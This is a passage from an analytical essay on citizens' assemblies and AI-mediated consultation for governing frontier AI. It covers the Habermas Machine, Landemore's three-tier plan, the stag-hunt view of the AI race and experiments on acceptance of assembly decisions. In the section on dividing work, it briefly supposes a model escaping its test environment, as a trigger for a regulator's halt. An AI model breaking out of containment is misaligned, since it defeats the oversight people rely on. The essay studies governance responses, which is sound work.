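Members of an assembly can explain and defend what they decided, as members of the French climate convention did when they met again to judge the government's response. The people Anthropic interviewed have no joint position to defend, and most are strangers to one another. On this view, people consulted through AI never become a group that takes responsibility for a shared judgment, and whoever summarises their opinions is responsible for the summary.

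This objection is weaker against the Habermas Machine than against the interviews. Its participants criticised the text and voted on it, and in two thirds of rounds they said the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original opinion did. That is a real form of ownership, but each person accepted the text individually. We don't know whether they would stand by it if a government ignored it or a friend challenged them about it.

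*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises a related criticism by Volpe (2025), who points out that Habermas did not think deliberation should be organised to produce consensus, so a machine that searches for the most acceptable statement may work against the kind of discussion he had in mind. DeepMind replies that a statement can set out a disagreement fairly, and that people may endorse it for that reason. This is a good answer for a group that wants to understand its own views, but it is less useful to a public body that has to choose between two policies.

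Other designs need less from people, or nothing. *Habermolt* (2026) notes that however fast the machine works, participants still have to read, write and come back, and it proposes AI representatives that deliberate on their behalf. Revel and Pénigaud (2025) report in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* that some researchers simulate a whole citizens' assembly and use its conclusions to train AI systems. They recall a 1955 story by Isaac Asimov in which a computer interviews a single voter and then decides who will run the country.

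Predictions of individual opinions are still rough. Remesh, a consultation platform that the UN has used in peacebuilding, predicts the votes that participants did not cast and reportedly gets 75 to 80 per cent of them right. Errors at that rate can turn a majority into a minority if they are more common for one side than the other. Suppose 55 per cent of people support a proposal, and a model predicts supporters correctly 70 per cent of the time and opponents 85 per cent. Its overall accuracy is about 77 per cent, but it predicts only 45 per cent support (0.55 × 0.70 + 0.45 × 0.15).

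Better models will reduce such errors, and simulations may already be useful for testing a questionnaire or finding arguments that a briefing has missed. But even a perfect prediction would only be a forecast of what people would say. An organiser who consults only simulations gives people no chance to read the arguments and then change their minds, set conditions or refuse to take part.

### Checks on the mediator

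DeepMind and Anthropic own the AI mediators, and they also build the kind of systems whose future the public might want to decide. Anthropic wrote the interview questions, and its model conducted the interviews, sorted them and selected the quotations. The company is willing to publish awkward results, such as its Public Record survey's finding that only 15 per cent of Americans trust AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. But that survey had fixed answers that YouGov could count, whereas the results of open-ended interviews depend far more on the judgment of whoever sorts them.

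Landemore wants AI companies to begin a worldwide consultation at once and let slower human assemblies correct it. She suggests having several models discuss the public's input so that their disagreements are recorded. How much this helps depends on whether the models make different mistakes. If three models each overlook a minority concern 10 per cent of the time, independently, all three will overlook it once in 1,000 cases. If they tend to miss the same concerns, all three may overlook it nearly 10 per cent of the time. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) found that American values persist in Chinese models, so using developers from rival countries does not guarantee independence. Chinese and American models do differ on subjects such as Taiwan, where a second model would be a useful check.

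Landemore also recommends reporting results by region, as Anthropic already does, so that a worldwide average doesn't hide real disagreements. But regional reporting doesn't make a sample representative, and the figures for sub-Saharan Africa still come from about 2,000 people who use Claude.

DeepMind has released its questions and data, so others can test its claims. Anthropic promised its interviewees privacy and published selected quotations, but it could still let independent researchers read a random sample of transcripts under a confidentiality agreement. If they sorted 500 transcripts by hand, they could estimate how common each worry was to within about 4 percentage points. A large difference from Claude's figures would reveal a slant. The researchers could also look for demands that fit none of the company's categories.

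The remaining check is to ask participants whether they accept the result. OpenAI did not do this with the rule changes that its automated system drafted in 2025, and Anthropic's interviewees had no text to approve. An organiser could announce how much support the final statement needs, then send it to everyone who contributed and let them reject it. Approval by people who have seen only one text is weaker than a choice between several, so the organiser should also send the strongest rival draft. Revel and Pénigaud would still use the outcome to guide further debate and warn against using it to make binding decisions. If all 80,508 of Anthropic's interviewees approved a statement, they would represent about one in every 100,000 people alive.

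## Proposals for a global assembly on frontier AI

Most public consultations on AI have taken the pace of development as given and asked people about features, uses or rules. Several groups now want a worldwide process on frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems at a given time, and some want it to help decide how fast companies build them. The idea dates back at least to 2023, when Landemore, Sorota and Tang recommended sortition for governing AI in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way*. Since then, the heads of some leading AI companies have begun to say they would like to develop it more slowly.

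### The race as a stag hunt

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for AI models to improve more slowly and promised independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed within hours and made the same promise. Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, argue that this agreement does not stop the race, because the governments of the United States and China are competing as well as the companies. American companies and officials cite China as their main reason for opposing binding rules, so the race between countries keeps the race between companies going.

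Landemore and Tang think such a race is closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma, the game it is often compared to, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In the stag hunt, which takes its name from a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau, a group of hunters can bring down a stag only if everyone stays at their post. Any of them can catch a hare alone, but then the stag escapes and the others go hungry. Every hunter would rather share the stag, and goes after a hare only for fear that someone else will. On this view, a lab or a country would prefer a shared slowdown to a temporary lead that might ruin everyone, including itself.

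An example with invented numbers shows how much trust this takes. Suppose two sides each choose whether to pace themselves or race. Pacing is worth 4 to each side if both do it and 0 to a side that does it alone, while racing is worth 3 whatever the other side does. If *p* is the chance that the other side paces, pacing is worth 4*p* on average, which is more than 3 only when *p* is above 75 per cent. A side that puts the chance at 70 per cent would do better on average by racing, even though both sides would be better off if they both paced themselves.

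More players make this harder. A lab with five rivals, any one of which can spoil the hunt, needs a 75 per cent chance that all five hold back. If they decide independently, each must be about 94 per cent likely to do so.

Landemore and Tang's remedy is assurance, which they say requires verification and a witness that all sides trust. The evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could provide the verification. But the labs engage these evaluators and define the risk thresholds, so a rival has little reason to believe a favorable report. Landemore and Tang therefore want a citizens' assembly that represents the diversity of humanity and is independent of both frontier labs and national governments.

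### How an assembly might improve the odds

A witness helps by changing what each side believes about the other. Suppose a government thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that its rival is pacing, and a witness then reports that it is. If the witness would report pacing 90 per cent of the time when the rival is pacing and 20 per cent of the time when it is secretly racing, the government should raise its estimate to 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.08), or 87 per cent, and pacing becomes the better choice. If the witness would instead report pacing 60 per cent of the time when the rival is secretly racing, the estimate rises only to 69 per cent, and the government should still race.

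A global assembly on frontier AI would have to be both well-intentioned and hard to fool. A hundred people drawn by lot cannot inspect a data centre and would have to rely on evaluators. But they could choose the evaluators, question them and set the thresholds, which would take those powers away from the labs. They would also be harder to lobby than a permanent committee, at least until the draw, because nobody would know who the members were.

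The American and Chinese governments might not trust a global assembly on frontier AI. Recruiting freely under authoritarian governments was hard for the 2021 climate assembly, so an American official could doubt that Chinese members spoke for themselves, while a Chinese official could object that Western foundations had paid for most of the 2021 assembly.

An assembly could also define pacing. Two rival sides that both promise to slow down may mean different things, and each may then think the other is cheating. A published limit, such as a test that a model must pass before training continues, gives both sides the same rule to monitor. Experts could write such a limit too, but the two sides may more easily accept one that neither of them drafted.

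The payoffs can also change. If evaluators caught a cheat early enough for the other side to catch up, pacing alone might be worth 2 instead of 0, and the required chance would fall from 75 to 50 per cent. Sanctions that cut the value of racing from 3 to 2 would have the same effect, but an assembly could only ask governments to impose them.

All this assumes that the race is a stag hunt. If racing against a rival that holds back is worth 5, because the winner gains a lasting advantage, then racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, and proof that the rival is holding back makes no difference. President Trump seems to see the contest this way. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* that in September 2026 he rejected calls for a slowdown and told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins".

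The game the two sides are playing depends largely on how dangerous they think it would be to take the lead alone. Suppose taking the lead is worth 6 if nothing goes wrong and 0 if it ends in catastrophe, while a shared slowdown is worth 4. The slowdown is then better only if the risk of catastrophe is above one in three. An assembly might persuade some leaders or voters that the risk is higher than they thought, but scientists with good evidence would probably have more success.

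### Landemore's three tiers

In August 2026, a month before the essay with Tang, Landemore published a plan for a worldwide consultation on what AI is for. Its three tiers run at different speeds.

In the first tier of Landemore's proposal, AI companies would use their chatbots to ask people what they want from AI, what it should never be allowed to do and who should govern it. ChatGPT alone passed a billion monthly users in June 2026, and Landemore expects a short statement of widely shared wishes within months. In the second tier, people would discuss that draft online, with AI facilitating, and could replace parts of it. The third tier consists of local and national citizens' assemblies in every country, with referendums where possible. Their results would go to a global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the earlier texts. Landemore wants the UN to convene this assembly so that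 technology companies do not end up owning a process they started.

The tiers are ordered as a hedge: if very powerful AI arrives soon, the world will at least have the interim statement, and if it takes longer, the slower tiers can correct it. But that first draft would influence everything after it. It would draw on the opinions of chatbot users, as summarised by the companies' own models, with whatever biases those models have. If AI develops as fast as Landemore fears, the slower tiers will never get to correct the draft, and only the least representative tier will have any effect.

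Landemore concedes that such a statement would have limited legitimacy, but replies that men wrote most early democratic constitutions for men, and that later generations corrected these texts instead of throwing them out. This is a fair reply for rules that people can revisit, but it doesn't help if the statement permits something irreversible, because the people left out of the first draft would be heard too late to prevent it.

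She compares the statement's eventual force to that of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. No court could enforce the statement, but governments and campaigners would cite it, and countries that flouted it would damage their reputations. However, governments themselves adopted the declaration in the UN General Assembly in 1948, by 48 votes to none with eight abstentions. A text from a public consultation would lack that backing unless governments voted for it too. The two main treaties that turned the declaration into binding law took effect only in 1976, and a 28-year delay would be long for a rule about AI.

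Landemore also expects countries that refuse to take part to lose access to joint safety research and favourable deals on chips. That might worry a European government, but it would hardly worry the United States, whose companies design most of the chips.

### Five options and the Citizens' Track

Other proposals would begin with less. In September 2024 Connected by Data published a paper with five options for global deliberation on AI:

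- a citizens' review of the results of AI summits and scientific reports;
- an independent global assembly on AI;
- a series of dialogues in many parts of the world;
- a consultation that uses technology to gather the views of very large numbers of people;
- the addition of AI to the agenda of other citizens' assemblies.

None of these proposals would authorise anyone to build a system or to stop building one. They differ in how directly they would reach someone who has that authority. An independent assembly can choose its subject most freely, but nobody is waiting for its answer. A review of a summit reaches ministers who are meeting anyway and could agree to reply. Adding AI to another assembly's agenda may be the easiest way to get a response, if a parliament has already promised to respond to that assembly.

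Connected by Data and its partners have since combined these ideas into the Citizens' Track. More than 50 people joined the first meeting, held with the democracy section of the Swiss foreign ministry, according to Connected by Data's *How can the voices of affected communities be placed more central* (2026). The organisers aimed to have something to present in Geneva in July 2026 at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of governments and other groups. *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Davies, 2026) asked the UN to make use of the public's desire to take part in the debate.

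*A Citizens Track on AI Governance* sets out the plan. Davies wrote the white paper with three co-authors, including Rich Wilson, who helped organise the 2021 climate assembly. Local groups would hold "community assemblies" on AI, and UN meetings and AI summits would create "docking points", places in their programmes to hear the results and engage with them. The white paper also recommends that funders pay for the local groups and the institutions that connect them to the summits. As with the community assemblies of 2021, participants need not be chosen by lottery, so even hundreds of these assemblies could reveal concerns that diplomats have missed but could not show how widely people around the world share them.

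The Citizens' Track launched on 7 July on the sidelines of the Dialogue, with a warning that AI rules need public participation to be legitimate (MLex's *AI rules need public input to avoid legitimacy crisis* (2026)). The next day, its organisers ran a session at a larger event in the UN's Geneva headquarters. Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026) reports that 180 people attended the event, including 19 government representatives and 17 people from industry. Advice at the session included raising money locally to stay independent and telling participants what became of their work. In another session that day, attendees complained that the UN had not been open about how outside contributions affect its decisions.

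The Dialogue had other priorities. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the two ambassadors who chaired it saw growing agreement that AI could help development, and that gaps in computing power, data and skills determine which countries benefit. Among the recurring themes, CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* lists co-operation with "multistakeholder engagement", a phrase that covers companies and charities as well as the public. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), by three legal scholars, found that governments' statements contained very little about a forum to keep AI development from threatening peace or security. Anyone who wants a global body to slow frontier AI would need such a forum.

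At the end of July the Citizens' Track had no dedicated budget for its next steps. Connected by Data was planning a small unit to run it and hoped that hundreds of community assemblies would feed into the next Dialogue. The project's website, Citizens' Track on AI, advertised September workshops to design a toolkit for these assemblies. According to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the second Dialogue takes place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, so the organisers had less than eight months left.

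Even a successful docking point would only give the public a hearing. The Dialogue's chairs could also promise a written answer to each recommendation, as Ireland's government did, but they could answer only for the Dialogue, which cannot bind the countries that attend it.

The Global Coalition for Inclusive AI Governance wants more than 10,000 people around the world to deliberate about AI governance. Missions Publiques, the consultancy that ran the two panels in Brussels, and the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab launched the coalition at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. If the 10,000 places were distributed by population, a country of 10 million people would have about 12. That would be a great improvement on an assembly of 100, though it would not solve the problem of who volunteers or who writes the question. The coalition does not seem to have published a running total, so its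 progress is unclear. It is now listed as a supporter of the Citizens' Track, and the two projects may share results.

### The case for starting locally

Some supporters of citizens' assemblies think a global one is a mistake. One is Chwalisz, who founded DemocracyNext, a foundation that promotes citizens' assemblies. In *The Case for Local and Regional Public Engagement in Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Verhulst and Chwalisz (2025) object that the world has "no public authority with teeth" to carry out members' recommendations. They also find global recommendations too broad to act on. Their example is the 2021 climate declaration, which made seven one-sentence demands, and they find it hard to name anything that changed because of it.

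Verhulst and Chwalisz would rather spend the money close to where people encounter AI, for example on an assembly about AI in a health service or about students' use of chatbots. They call this approach AI localism, and a database at the GovLab, a research centre that Verhulst co-founded, contains 153 examples. Local people know things about a system's effects that a global meeting would miss, and they can see whether anyone acts on their advice. Verhulst and Chwalisz also expect working locally to help a project earn a "social license", a community's informal acceptance, which a company can lack even when it obeys the law.

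The complaint about vagueness is partly out of date, since some of the 2026 global assembly's demands, such as the one on farm subsidies, are specific enough to check. The lack of an enforcer is a much harder problem. AI localism avoids it by focusing on decisions that local bodies can enforce. A health authority, for example, can enforce rules in its own hospitals, but it can't decide whether a company on another continent trains a more capable model, or keep out the effects.

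Local governments have some power over frontier AI because companies need places to build data centres. Snohomish County, for example, temporarily halted their construction. But a company can build in the next county, so such bans slow development only if many places adopt them. Verhulst and Chwalisz also suggest EU-wide assemblies, which would come closer to having an enforcer because EU law applies to any company that sells AI in the EU. The EU has much less power, however, over what companies train elsewhere.

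Verhulst and Chwalisz say they want local assemblies to support global governance, not replace it. The Data Tank, another organisation Verhulst co-founded, also supports the Citizens' Track.

### Speed and secrecy

Assemblies are slow. The second global assembly took about six months from its lottery of places to its last session, not counting planning or fundraising. Landemore would therefore start with a faster and cruder consultation. DemocracyNext suggests that deliberation may be "an intentional way to slow things down just enough" to reach decisions that people accept. This works only if somebody has to wait for the result, as a government would if it could not license a system until an assembly reported. An assembly does not slow down a company that continues training while the members talk.

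A standing assembly would avoid the delay of recruiting a new one each time. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* describes a representative American council of 100 people who would serve for two years after three months of briefing. The council would select three constitutions for AI models from a pool of candidates, which is quicker than drafting its own. But frontier labs would supply part of the pool, so they would keep some control over the options.

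Secrecy is harder to deal with. An evaluator who discovers that a model can shut down a power grid should not show 100 assembly members how. Even if each member had a 99 per cent chance of keeping the secret, the chance that all 100 would keep it would be about 37 per cent.

Members can sometimes make a decision without seeing confidential details. Legislators set drink-drive limits without seeing individual blood tests, and an assembly could decide how much danger should block a release without learning how an attack works. But the members could not tell whether the evaluators had measured the danger correctly, or whether a company was calling something secret to avoid embarrassment. A few members could examine the evidence in confidence and report back, but the others would have to trust them, much as the public has to trust the assembly.

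### Dividing the work

An assembly is better suited to deciding how much risk people should bear, and for what benefits, than to finding out why a model has escaped from its test environment. The investigation requires specialists, secret evidence and a quick answer, which decisions about acceptable risk usually don't. In an emergency, officials have to act fast but should not have unlimited power, so an assembly could help by setting limits on their response beforehand.

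Suppose parliament enacts a national assembly's recommendation that a regulator may stop a company's training for up to 30 days if evaluators find that a model has broken out of its test environment. Only parliament can extend the order. Officials could then act the same night, and the company would know in advance what to expect. Afterwards, a new panel, chosen by a separate lottery so that nobody judges their own rules, would hear what happened and report on whether the officials and the company had kept to the limits.

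This arrangement has weaknesses. Emergencies seldom happen the way people imagined, so officials would still have to interpret the limits. The experts who tell an assembly how likely a disaster is will strongly influence how much risk its members accept. And a review cannot repair irreversible damage, even if it assigns blame.

It fits the stag hunt better than an assembly that tries to do everything. The limits define pacing for both sides, evaluators check whether both are complying, and the prospect of a review gives each side some reason to think that cheating would be discovered. In the example, though, the limits have force because parliament enacted them, and no parliament has authority over both the United States and China. A global assembly could at best draft a common text, which each country would then have to enact.

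### What the polls leave out

It may seem unnecessary to ask an assembly about the pace of AI when pollsters already have. Hendrix collected five American polls from 2026.

| Poll | Dates | Finding | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September | 77% say companies should stop or slow down until their systems' safety can be evaluated | Not published | Not published |
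| The Economist/YouGov | 2–5 October | 71% say AI is advancing too quickly | 82% | 59% |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 64% say AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% |
| Fox News | 23–26 January | 59% say the use of AI is moving too quickly | 64% | 54% |
| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September | 55% say companies should stop or slow down | 68% | 41% |

Quinnipiac and CBS both asked what companies should do, less than two weeks apart, but their results differed by 22 points. Wording probably explains much of the gap. Quinnipiac's options for slower development included a reason and an end point, the evaluation of safety, while CBS's included neither. Thirty per cent chose to stop development in the Quinnipiac poll, compared with 12 per cent in the CBS poll. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal poll that also included a purpose, in which 63 per cent favoured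 pausing AI development and data centre construction to allow time for safeguards.

Most Americans want AI to slow down, but it is hard to say by how much or on what terms. *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* (Frazier 2026) notes that polls give only broad indications of how people would judge different proposals. None of the five questions mentioned a cost or asked what the United States should do if China kept going. In a stag hunt, the answer to the question about China is the most important thing to know. Someone who wants both countries to slow down would give all five pollsters the same answer as someone who wants America to slow down regardless.

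A deliberative poll could separate support for a unilateral slowdown from support for one that China joins. Participants might choose between slowing down whatever China does, slowing down only if inspectors confirm that China is doing the same, and continuing at the current pace. They would answer before and after hearing about the medicines a slowdown might delay and the attacks it might prevent. If 60 per cent wanted to slow down but only 25 per cent would do it alone, a president would know that the public supported an agreement and opposed unilateral action. This would be more useful than another headline figure but no more binding, since the Trump administration has already rejected a slowdown that a majority wants.

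These polls also cover only Americans, who make up about 4 per cent of the world's population. EJIL: Talk! identifies universal access to AI as a recurring theme of the UN meeting in Geneva, and Landemore expects people in Africa and India to put more weight on development than Western publics do. If seats were allocated by population, people from poorer countries would hold most of them. They might well decide that frontier AI should be developed faster, or that its speed matters less than who gets to use it. Landemore and Tang present their assembly as a way to slow AI down, but members who were free to set the pace could also speed it up, so a petition would better suit anyone who would accept only a slowdown.

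## Whether people outside an assembly accept its decisions

An assembly on the pace of AI would disappoint many people whatever it recommended. Political scientists have used hypothetical assemblies on more ordinary subjects to study how the losing side reacts. Outsiders tend to see a decision as fairer if an assembly took part in it, but the effect is modest, and it shrinks or reverses when politicians ignore the assembly's recommendations.

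### Two kinds of experiment

In a vignette experiment, each person reads one version of a made-up decision. One group might read that parliament raised a tax, and another that parliament raised it on the advice of a citizens' assembly. The researchers assign the versions at random, so the groups are alike on average and any large difference in their answers comes from the difference between the versions.

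In a conjoint experiment, each person compares two invented assemblies, picks one, and repeats this with several new pairs. The size of the assembly, its powers and other features vary at random. The effect of a feature is the difference it makes to the chance of being picked, averaged over all the other features:

effect of binding power = P(picked | binding) − P(picked | advisory)

A conjoint experiment can test many features of an assembly at once, but it measures which assembly people prefer. Someone may prefer one assembly to another and still reject its decisions.

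Both designs are better at measuring differences in acceptance than its overall level. A respondent who rates their acceptance of a decision at 7 out of 10 has not had to pay a tax or lose a job because of it. The researchers also assure respondents that the invented assembly's members were drawn at random and listened to experts. After a real decision, politicians on the losing side would probably dispute both claims.

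### When everyone loses

People who get the decision they want seldom object to how it was made, so in *Scaling Up?*, Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022) studied reactions to unwelcome decisions. They asked 1,309 Irish adults whether the state should pay every adult a basic income of €200 a week, replacing most other benefits and funded by higher taxes. Each person then read that the decision had gone against their own answer. The versions they read differed in whether a citizens' assembly had given advice, whether the final decision followed that advice, and whether parliament or a referendum had made it.

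The table shows average scores out of 10, worked out from the study's regression results.

| Who decided | Role of the assembly | Fairness of the process | Willingness to accept the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament | None | 4.7 | 5.5 |
| Parliament | Gave advice, which parliament rejected | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| Parliament | Gave advice, which parliament followed | 5.9 | 6.3 |
| Referendum | None | 6.3 | 6.8 |
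| Referendum | Gave advice, which voters rejected | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| Referendum | Gave advice, which voters followed | 6.9 | 7.1 |

When a decision followed an assembly's advice, fairness ratings rose by about one point on average and acceptance by a little over half a point. When the decision went against the advice, fairness ratings still rose by almost half a point, but acceptance did not change significantly. A referendum had a larger effect than either, raising fairness ratings by about 1.5 points and acceptance by 1.2. People on the losing side rated a referendum alone higher than a parliament that had followed an assembly, probably in part because they could have voted in the referendum themselves.

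Even without an assembly, people who did not get the outcome they wanted rated their acceptance of an ordinary parliamentary decision at 5.5 out of 10. The best combination of procedures raised that rating by 1.6 points.

The result on rejected advice is harder to interpret because the experiment cannot separate the effect of ignoring an assembly from the effect of which side the assembly took. Parliament always decided against the reader's view, so the assembly had disagreed with the reader whenever parliament followed its advice and agreed with the reader whenever parliament rejected it. Some readers may have accepted defeat more easily because a group of well-informed citizens had also thought them wrong. They had not simply changed their minds, since opinions on the basic income shifted equally often in all six versions.

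After reading the story, 22 per cent of readers could not correctly say whether an assembly had been involved, and 40 per cent could not recall the final decision. The results were similar among those who remembered everything. Many people would probably miss such details of a real decision too, and an assembly that most people barely notice can't do much to make them accept the decision.

The benefit came entirely from people with little trust in politicians. Among those who rated their trust at 6 or more out of 10, an assembly made no difference, even when parliament followed its advice. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to win over people who distrust politicians. But Germann and colleagues warn that results for subgroups are less certain, and their sample had too few people with right-wing views or little education.

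Winners' views matter too, because an assembly that pleased only losers might annoy everyone else. In Dutch experiments that Germann and colleagues cite, both winners and losers thought a decision was fairer if an assembly had been involved, but in these experiments parliament always followed the assembly's recommendations.

### Ignored recommendations

*Can the use of minipublics backfire?* (Van Dijk and Lefevere, 2022) studied what happens when a government asks citizens for advice and then disregards it. In the summer of 2020, 3,102 people in Flanders, Belgium, read invented newspaper articles about how the Flemish government would spend an extra €10 million on transport. In some versions, 50 randomly chosen citizens recommended two measures, such as cycle lanes and railways, and the government adopted both, one or neither. In others, the government decided without consulting citizens.

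The table compares a government that fully adopted an assembly's recommendations, and one that rejected them outright, with one that only discussed the matter internally. All scales run from 1 to 7.

| | Government adopted both measures | Government adopted neither |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness of the process | +0.64 | −0.64 |
| Willingness to accept the decision | +0.45 | −0.53 |
| Trust in the government on transport | +0.20 | −0.26 |
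| Trust in the government in general | No significant change | −0.24 |

Asking for advice and rejecting it was therefore worse than never asking. For a government that expects to adopt either all of the advice or none of it, these figures suggest that an assembly will improve perceived fairness on average only if the chance of adoption is at least even. For acceptance, where the loss from rejecting the advice is larger than the gain from adopting it, the chance must be at least about 54 per cent (0.53 / 0.98).

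Governments often adopt only some of an assembly's recommendations. Van Dijk and Lefevere cite OECD figures for 55 cases, in which governments carried out all the recommendations of about four in ten bodies, some of the recommendations of five in ten, and none for one in ten. When the Flemish government adopted one of the two measures, scores for fairness and acceptance fell between those for full adoption and rejection. Neither experiment included a government that accepted a recommendation and then diluted it, as France did with many of its climate convention's proposals, or one that gave good reasons for saying no. The second omission is unfortunate because the most common promise governments make to assemblies is to give reasons for their decisions.

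The two studies found different effects when an assembly's advice was rejected. In Ireland, the assembly still improved perceived fairness slightly, while in Flanders a rejected assembly did as much harm as a successful one did good. The Irish readers had learned that the assembly agreed with them, which may have made the rejection easier to accept. The Flemish recommendations were drawn at random, regardless of what the reader wanted. The Flemish government had also set up the panel itself and then chosen different measures, which can easily look insincere. These explanations are guesses, and the countries, subjects and samples also differed. The Flemish volunteers were older, better educated and more interested in politics than the public.

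An older laboratory game that Van Dijk and Lefevere describe supports the more pessimistic result. One player split $20, keeping $17 and giving the other player $3. Recipients who had been allowed to say something beforehand thought the decision less fair, and were less satisfied with it, than those who had not. The chance to speak probably raised their hopes, which made the poor offer seem more insulting.

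### Advisory or binding assemblies

People in the conjoint experiments mostly do not want an assembly's decisions to be binding, though that would be one remedy for any resentment caused by ignored advice. In *Catching the ‘Deliberative Wave’?*, Goldberg and Bächtiger (2022) showed 2,039 people in Germany pairs of invented assemblies. Respondents preferred advisory assemblies, and also favoured ones that the government had convened and that included politicians. People dissatisfied with democracy were less opposed to binding powers, but on the whole were indifferent rather than in favour.

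In *Empowered Minipublics for Democratic Renewal?*, Goldberg, Lindell and Bächtiger (2024) ran a similar experiment with 6,057 people in Finland, Ireland and the United States. The table gives each feature's effect on the chance of being picked, in percentage points, using figures from the paper's supplement.

| Feature of the assembly | Finland | Ireland | United States | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
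| Binding decision instead of advice to officials | −4.9 | −2.8 | −4.7 | −4.1 |
| Large instead of small | +5.7 | +5.0 | +6.5 | +5.8 |
| Clear instead of narrow majority | +4.9 | +6.9 | +6.7 | +6.2 |
| Politicians and others sit with the citizens | +6.8 | +5.3 | +5.2 | +5.7 |
| Result matches the respondent's own view | +7.8 | +7.1 | +2.0 | +5.6 |

Goldberg and colleagues describe citizens as "very reluctant" to give assemblies binding power. The reluctance is consistent, but the 4.1-point effect is small. People picked a binding assembly about 47 times in 100 and an advisory one about 51 times. If the effects simply add up, people would prefer a binding assembly with a clear majority to an advisory one with a narrow majority. But the article also cites a study in Northern Ireland whose respondents considered a randomly selected body as legitimate as an elected one.

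Most of the objection disappears when a referendum follows the assembly's recommendation. The article reports no discernible difference between a referendum and plain advice, while the supplement shows a small advantage of 1.9 points for the referendum. Either way, people were more willing to give the final decision to the whole electorate than to the assembly.

Nearly half of the respondents (46 per cent) said they were not familiar with such assemblies, so their opinions rested largely on the short video and lists of arguments the researchers showed them. Experience may change minds, as the 4 per cent who said they had taken part in an assembly viewed binding powers 8.5 points more favourably than the rest. But that group was only about 260 people, and those who agree to join an assembly probably thought well of the idea beforehand.

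The last row of the table shows the effect of agreeing with an assembly's result, separately from the effect of its procedure. Each invented assembly supported or opposed a policy on climate change or immigration, and people were 5.6 points more likely to pick one that agreed with them. In Germany the figure was about 6.5 points. Getting the desired result therefore mattered at least as much as whether the assembly could make binding decisions. The American figure was much lower, at 2.0 points, for no obvious reason. All three figures are probably underestimates, because the researchers counted people with a neutral view of a policy as opponents of it.

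An organiser who surveys the public after an assembly on AI might find wide approval only because most people liked the recommendation. To learn whether a fair procedure helps to settle a dispute, the organiser would have to look at the answers of people who disliked the recommendation.

### AI and the losing side

In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could help people who lose a vote accept the result. They had 181 American online workers vote on three proposals: a minimum wage of $30 an hour, the use of race and gender in hiring to combat inequality, and a strong preference for hiring domestically. The participants were not chosen by lottery and did not discuss the proposals, so they were not a mini-public. As in the Irish study, everyone lost every vote.

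About half the participants first spent 45 minutes talking to an AI interviewer about their lives and opinions. Separately, about half saw a chart of the people interviewed, arranged by how strongly a model predicted they would support the proposal. These participants could click on a person to hear recordings of that person's experiences. This gave four groups of 42 to 48 people: interview and chart, interview only, chart only, and neither.

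Among people who had not been interviewed, the chart raised trust in the outcome by 0.71 standard deviations, about twice the effect of a successful assembly on perceived fairness in the Irish study. Understanding of the decision rose by 0.77 and willingness to abide by it rose by 0.34, though the second increase was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Opinions on the policies barely changed, so the chart did not work by persuading people that they had been wrong.

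The comparison favored the chart, because people without it saw only a result and a brief justification. The chart also increased trust much less among people who had been interviewed, by only about 0.18 (0.71 − 0.53). Fulay and colleagues suggest that interviewees felt more invested and reacted worse when the decision went against them, much like the players who spoke up and still received $3. A real system of this kind would have to interview the people it displays, so the smaller figure better indicates how they would react, although it is very imprecise with groups of this size.

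### Global and company assemblies

No published experiment appears to have measured how outsiders regard decisions by a global assembly, an assembly on AI or an assembly commissioned by a company. The existing results may not apply to these assemblies.

The samples and the hypothetical assemblies are all national. Earlier research reviewed by Van Dijk and Lefevere found that people support an assembly more if they see its members as similar to themselves. Americans held five of the 100 places in the 2021 global assembly, so most members would seem foreign to Americans, as they would to people nearly everywhere. Most of the research also comes from rich democracies. Paulis, in *Are Deliberative Mini-Publics Attractive Only to Citizens Living in Consolidated Democracies?*, compares Europe with Asia, but a decision about frontier AI would also affect people under governments that allow little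 criticism.

The institutions in these stories are familiar. Just over 60 per cent of the Irish sample had heard of their country's Citizens' Assembly, and all knew what a parliament was. A global assembly would have no parliament or government behind it, and people could not vote out those who ignored its advice.

In the three-country experiment, it made no significant difference whether a public body or an independent organisation convened the assembly, but the experiment did not test assemblies convened by companies. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues from the experience of social media that fair procedures can make people accept how a company uses its power without persuading them that it should have that power. However, the Irish assembly did most to increase acceptance among people who distrusted the politicians making the decision. Few Americans trust AI companies,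 so a company that followed an assembly's advice might gain more acceptance than a government would. The Flemish results suggest that a company that ignored the advice would be worse off than if it had not asked for it.

The stakes were also modest, or the decisions were easy to undo. Flanders can build different cycle lanes next year, and a later Irish parliament could introduce the basic income an earlier one rejected. Among the Irish losers, those who cared most about the subject responded to an assembly in much the same way as the others, which is somewhat reassuring. But nobody has asked people to accept a decision they believe could get them killed, or one that delays a treatment they need.

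An experiment could fill part of this gap fairly cheaply. Researchers could ask people in the United States, China, India and Nigeria whether they want AI development to slow down, then show each person a decision that went against their answer. Different versions would attribute the decision to a global assembly, a national assembly, the respondent's own government or an AI company, and would vary whether anyone had followed an assembly's advice. The case would still be imaginary, and people in China might not answer freely.

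### Approval and the right to decide

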